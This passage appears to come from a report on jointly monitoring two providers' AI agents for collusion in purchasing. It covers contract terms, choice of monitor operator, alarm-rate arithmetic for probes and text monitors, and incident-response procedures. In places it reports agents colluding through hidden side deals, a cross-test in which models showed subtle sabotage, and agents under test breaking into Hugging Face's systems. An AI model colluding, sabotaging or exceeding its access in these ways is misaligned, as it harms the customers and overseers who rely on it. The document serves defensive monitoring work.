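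The table compares the clauses that matter most for joint monitoring. The OpenAI column uses the May 2025 version of the company's terms. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, so a customer should check the current wording of each clause before relying on it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Training a monitor on the model's outputs | Bans training competing models, with no stated exception for classifiers | Allows classifiers that the customer does not distribute or sell |
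| Working out how the model or service works | Banned | Banned, including "model extraction or stealing attacks" |
| Outside checks that the customer can see | None in the main terms | The latest security audit report, at most once a year |
| Suspending the service | Allowed for suspected misuse, among other reasons, with no liability for the customer's losses | Allowed for breaches, legal reasons and security emergencies, with reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow |
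| The most that a customer can usually recover | The previous 12 months' fees | The previous 12 months' fees, with no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |

The manufacturer in this example pays A about $24,000 a year, and the liability cap in either contract would let it recover little more than that, however much a corrupt order cost. OpenAI's cap has an exception for gross negligence, so a provider might prefer not to see warnings. If it ignored a high score, a customer could argue that this was grossly negligent and that the cap no longer applied.

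Some of the tests described earlier could also breach these terms. A might mistake a staged order for misuse and suspend the account. Training B's probe could also be a breach, because the training conversations would include messages written by A's model, and B would sell the resulting probe as part of its service. If A were OpenAI, the exception for classifiers would not cover this, because it applies only to classifiers that the customer keeps to itself. It is unclear, though, whether a probe counts as a competing model.

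The manufacturer would therefore need a supplement to each provider's standard contract, with at least these terms:

- The provider sends the agreed record for every message and gives notice of model updates.
- The manufacturer may stage collusion, and each provider may train its probe on the resulting conversations.
- The manufacturer may pass scores to the monitor's operator and an auditor, who must keep them confidential.
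- The provider is liable for withholding or falsifying a score, but not for a probe's honest mistakes.
- Once the provider has passed on a high score, the manufacturer is responsible for deciding what to do about the order.

The last two terms address much of A's worry about liability, but a supplier that loses money can still sue because it has not signed the contract. The supplement should also override the providers' right to change their terms. Anthropic can change its terms with 30 days' notice, and the manufacturer might need longer than that to find and calibrate a replacement.

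### What could change a provider's mind

A group of large customers could ask providers for what the manufacturer cannot get alone, and governments are among the largest customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for fields such as health and defence. These rules could also require monitoring scores. Once a provider had built a system to produce the scores for a health ministry, it could offer them to a manufacturer at little extra cost.

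Insurers could have a similar effect by charging less for monitored workflows. *Frontier AI Auditing* urges governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require AI companies that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. But an insurer needs to know how much a monitor reduces losses, and nobody has that figure for collusion between agents, so insurers seem more likely to follow the first few deployments than to prompt them.

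Regulators have so far pressed providers harder to admit evaluators than to serve customers. Charnock and colleagues report that, in addition to the commitments by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for embedded evaluators. An evaluator already working inside a provider could check that provider's collusion probe without negotiating access separately.

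Rival providers have also cooperated before. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies relaxed some of their external safeguards for the tests, and that OpenAI accessed Claude through its public interface. Fear of comparison did not stop the two competitors from running the tests or publishing unflattering results, such as Claude models' higher success rate at subtle sabotage.

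The episode also shows how fragile such cooperation can be. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier in the month the article appeared, after OpenAI's programmers allegedly breached its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. A one-off test can survive such a dispute, but a monitor that needs both companies' scores for every order might not. Each provider should therefore be required to give the manufacturer its scores under a contract that the other provider cannot affect.

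The Frontier Model Forum is a more durable example. Meserole (2026), its executive director, lists six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* says they signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that they have since shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, among other things.

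This is an exchange of knowledge between providers, and customers are not part of it. Providers could use it to share a newly discovered way for agents to collude, which they would all want to train their probes to detect, but it would not suit a stream of scores about one manufacturer's orders. It also does not include companies such as Moonshot, so it would not help if Provider B were Chinese.

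### Who should run the joint monitor

Someone has to receive the scores, combine them and raise the alarm. The four obvious candidates differ mainly in what they can see and what they stand to gain.

| Operator | Access | Conflict of interest | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployer | All messages and orders, plus the scores that providers send | May profit from its own agents' collusion, or ignore an alarm that would delay business | Low, mostly staff time for reviewing alarms |
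| One of the providers | Its own model's internals, plus its rival's scores | Could choose thresholds that make its own model look better | Low to run, but needs strict barriers around the rival's data |
| An independent auditor | Scores, plus whatever each provider lets it inspect | Depends on fees from companies that it checks | High, because it needs vetted experts and secure access to each provider |
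| A public body | Whatever the law or a voluntary agreement allows | May face political pressure, or want the data for other investigations | High, but paid from public funds |

A provider is the worst choice because receiving its rival's scores could breach competition law, and B would have little reason to trust A's thresholds. A public body has the most authority but no obvious reason to watch a manufacturer's purchases, and suppliers may object to a government office receiving data about their negotiations. The public body would be better suited to setting minimum standards and receiving reports of serious incidents.

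The manufacturer should run its own monitor as long as it governs the whole workflow. It loses money if its agents overpay, so it has good reason to take alarms seriously. But an independent auditor would be the better operator if the agents might collude in the manufacturer's favour, for example by fixing prices with a competitor's agents, or if several companies share the workflow.

Even when the manufacturer runs the monitor, it needs an auditor to check the providers. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and only the highest can rule out serious deception by the company under audit. The top two levels are not yet feasible. A manufacturer that wants protection against a determined cheat needs something close to the top level, so for now it can expect an auditor to catch only careless or occasional misreporting.

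Whoever pays the auditor may influence it. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and new payment models. It also proposes a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the US body that supervises accounting firms. For joint monitoring, deployers could pay a fee into a common fund, so that no provider hires its own auditor.

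Charnock and colleagues offer terms that an auditor's contract could copy. A developer that denies a request for information should give its reasons. The developer may redact sensitive details from the public report, but the evaluator keeps editorial control and notes any redaction that affects the conclusions. Serious unresolved concerns should go to the developer's board or another oversight body.

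Auditors also need deep enough access to do their job. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, but they could not query the main model under investigation. They also had so much material to review that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An auditor that first visits A after an alarm could easily run into the same problems.

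Software could take over some of the auditor's work. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) puts a language model in an enclave, where it reads a company's private files and answers an outsider's questions with only true, false, unsure or error. Each answer carries at most two bits, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. After an alarm, the manufacturer could ask whether the hidden reasoning of A's model mentioned a side deal, and A would not have to show anyone the text.

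Rowstron tested the design on the code behind 21 computer science papers, a very different task from detecting collusion. The design does not stop a company from planting instructions in its files to mislead the auditing model. It only keeps a signed record that could expose the trick later. The prototype can also send what it reads to an outside model such as GPT or Gemini. In joint monitoring that model might belong to B, so the auditing model should run entirely within the enclave.

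### How many alarms to expect

An operator that serves many deployers might score a million episodes a day, where an episode is one order or similar task from start to finish. Suppose that ten of them are collusive and that the monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate. Assume also that it catches 45% of collusive episodes, like the best probe so far for agents that choose freely whether to collude. The daily totals are

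$$999{,}990 \times 0.01 \approx 10{,}000 \text{ false alarms}, \qquad 10 \times 0.45 = 4.5 \text{ true ones}.$$

Only about one alarm in 2,200 would be real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the operator would need 208 people working eight-hour days, and they would still miss more than half of the collusion.

A stricter threshold reduces the workload but misses more true cases. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that catches 45% of true cases at a 1% false-alarm rate catches about 19% at 0.1%. The operator would then get about 1,000 false alarms and two true ones a day.

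A second check by a text monitor works better. The example in the table assumes this monitor reads the agents' prompts and private messages and catches 49% of collusion at a 1% false-alarm rate, as Mohsin and Rahman's word-count classifier did. It also assumes the monitor's errors are unrelated to the probe's.

| Rule | False alarms a day | Collusive episodes caught, out of ten | Alarms for each true one | Reviewers needed |
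|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at 1% | 10,000 | 4.5 | 2,200 | 208 |
| Probe at 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.9 | 540 | 21 |
| Probe at 1%, then text at 10% | 1,000 | 3.8 | 260 | 21 |
| Probe at 1%, then text at 1% | 100 | 2.2 | 46 | 2 |

The second and third rows require the same number of reviewers, but the text check catches twice as much. A lenient text monitor removes 90% of the probe's false alarms while keeping about 85% of its true ones. Raising the probe's threshold also removes 90% of the false alarms but loses more than half of the true ones.

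The assumption that the probe's errors and the text monitor's errors are unrelated is probably too optimistic. Agents that coordinate privately for honest reasons caused some of the probe's worst false alarms, and a text monitor may flag them too. If the honest episodes the probe flags were ten times as likely as other honest episodes to set off the text monitor, the last row would have 1,000 false alarms instead of 100, and about one alarm in 450 would be real.

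The rate of collusion matters even more, and nobody has measured it in real workflows. If ten in a million orders were collusive, a manufacturer with 10,000 orders a month would get one every ten months. Its probe would catch one every 22 months, after about 2,200 false alarms. If each alarm took ten minutes to check and staff time cost an assumed $60 an hour, each collusive order caught would cost about $22,000, so the manufacturer should use the probe only on orders large enough to justify the expense. The strict text check would raise only one false alarm a month, but it would catch one collusive order roughly every four years.

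Reviewers who see only false alarms for months will start to dismiss alarms without much thought. The staged orders that test the providers can also help with this. If the manufacturer plants a few each month without telling its reviewers which ones they are, it can measure how often the reviewers recognise a true alarm.

### What happens after an alarm

The parties need to agree on how to respond to alarms before the monitor goes live, because an alarm leaves little time to negotiate. OpenAI rewrote its procedure in 2026. According to its technical report on a security incident that July, its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging a concern. Teams paged about a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

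That rule makes sense when severe alerts are rare. At 10,000 false alarms a day, more than 200 would arrive every half hour, and the operator would be pausing agents constantly. For purchasing, pausing the order is better than pausing the agent. Holding one payment for a day usually does little harm, whereas stopping the negotiating agent would interrupt all its other orders.

A workable procedure for the manufacturer might look like this:

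| Stage | Who learns of it | What stops, and who decides | Who examines the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The joint score and the text check both raise an alarm | The manufacturer's reviewer | Software holds the payment until the reviewer decides | The reviewer, using the manufacturer's own logs |
| The reviewer cannot explain the order | Named contacts at A and B, each told separately | The manufacturer takes the agents off the order and may limit their permissions | A and B, each for its own model |
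| The evidence points to a hidden goal in A's model | A's safety team and the auditor, plus a regulator if the law requires a report | The manufacturer stops using A's model; A decides whether to withdraw it from other customers | The auditor, with A's stored activations |
| The alarm proves false | Everyone who heard about it earlier | The manufacturer releases the order | Nobody, and the parties delete the extra evidence on an agreed date |

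If nobody responds, the payment should stay on hold. OpenAI is building a similar default, which would end an evaluation when the people it pages do not reply. A provider or supplier that disputes an alarm should have a fixed time, perhaps two working days, to submit evidence that explains the order.

Only the manufacturer can pause every agent, because it controls the software that connects them. A can suspend its own model but not B's, and the two providers must not agree to suspend service together. A sudden suspension could cause damage if it left an order half finished, so the contract should require A to warn the manufacturer first unless there is an emergency.

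While an order is under investigation, the parties should stop all routine deletion of its records and keep the messages, tool calls, signed score records and stored activations. They also need to decide who may open the activations. In Rowstron's design, only the company under audit can decrypt the detailed record, which protects its secrets but also lets it withhold damaging evidence.

The storage arrangement for zero-retention customers suggests a fairer rule. In that arrangement, the manufacturer holds A's activations in an encrypted file, and A holds the key. If A also gives the auditor a copy of the key, the manufacturer and the auditor can examine the evidence together even if A later refuses, but neither can do so alone.

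Reports to outsiders need a separate procedure. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* (2026) warns against treating these three activities as the same thing. It explains that reporting usually runs one way, from a company to an authority, after the event, while response happens in real time and needs information to flow in several directions between the affected parties. A report sent to a regulator within a legal deadline would not help B find its part of the record while the order is still on hold.

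### When two organisations hold parts of the record

The July 2026 incident shows how long this can take. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Each company held only part of the evidence, even though all the agents ran on OpenAI's models and the incident involved no collusion across providers.

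Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model had caused them. OpenAI, which had records of its agents, contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' behaviour, and at first nothing suggested a link with the break-in.

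The two companies discovered on 20 July that they were investigating the same event, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure and three days after their first contact. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own investigation, and had seen one of OpenAI's server names and the same outside account in its logs. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

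They made the connection through identifiers that happened to appear in both sets of records. In the purchasing workflow, the random order code would do this, as long as the manufacturer attaches it to every request. The manufacturer should also keep a current list of security contacts at both providers. After an alarm, it can send each provider the code and ask it to preserve the matching records within the hour.
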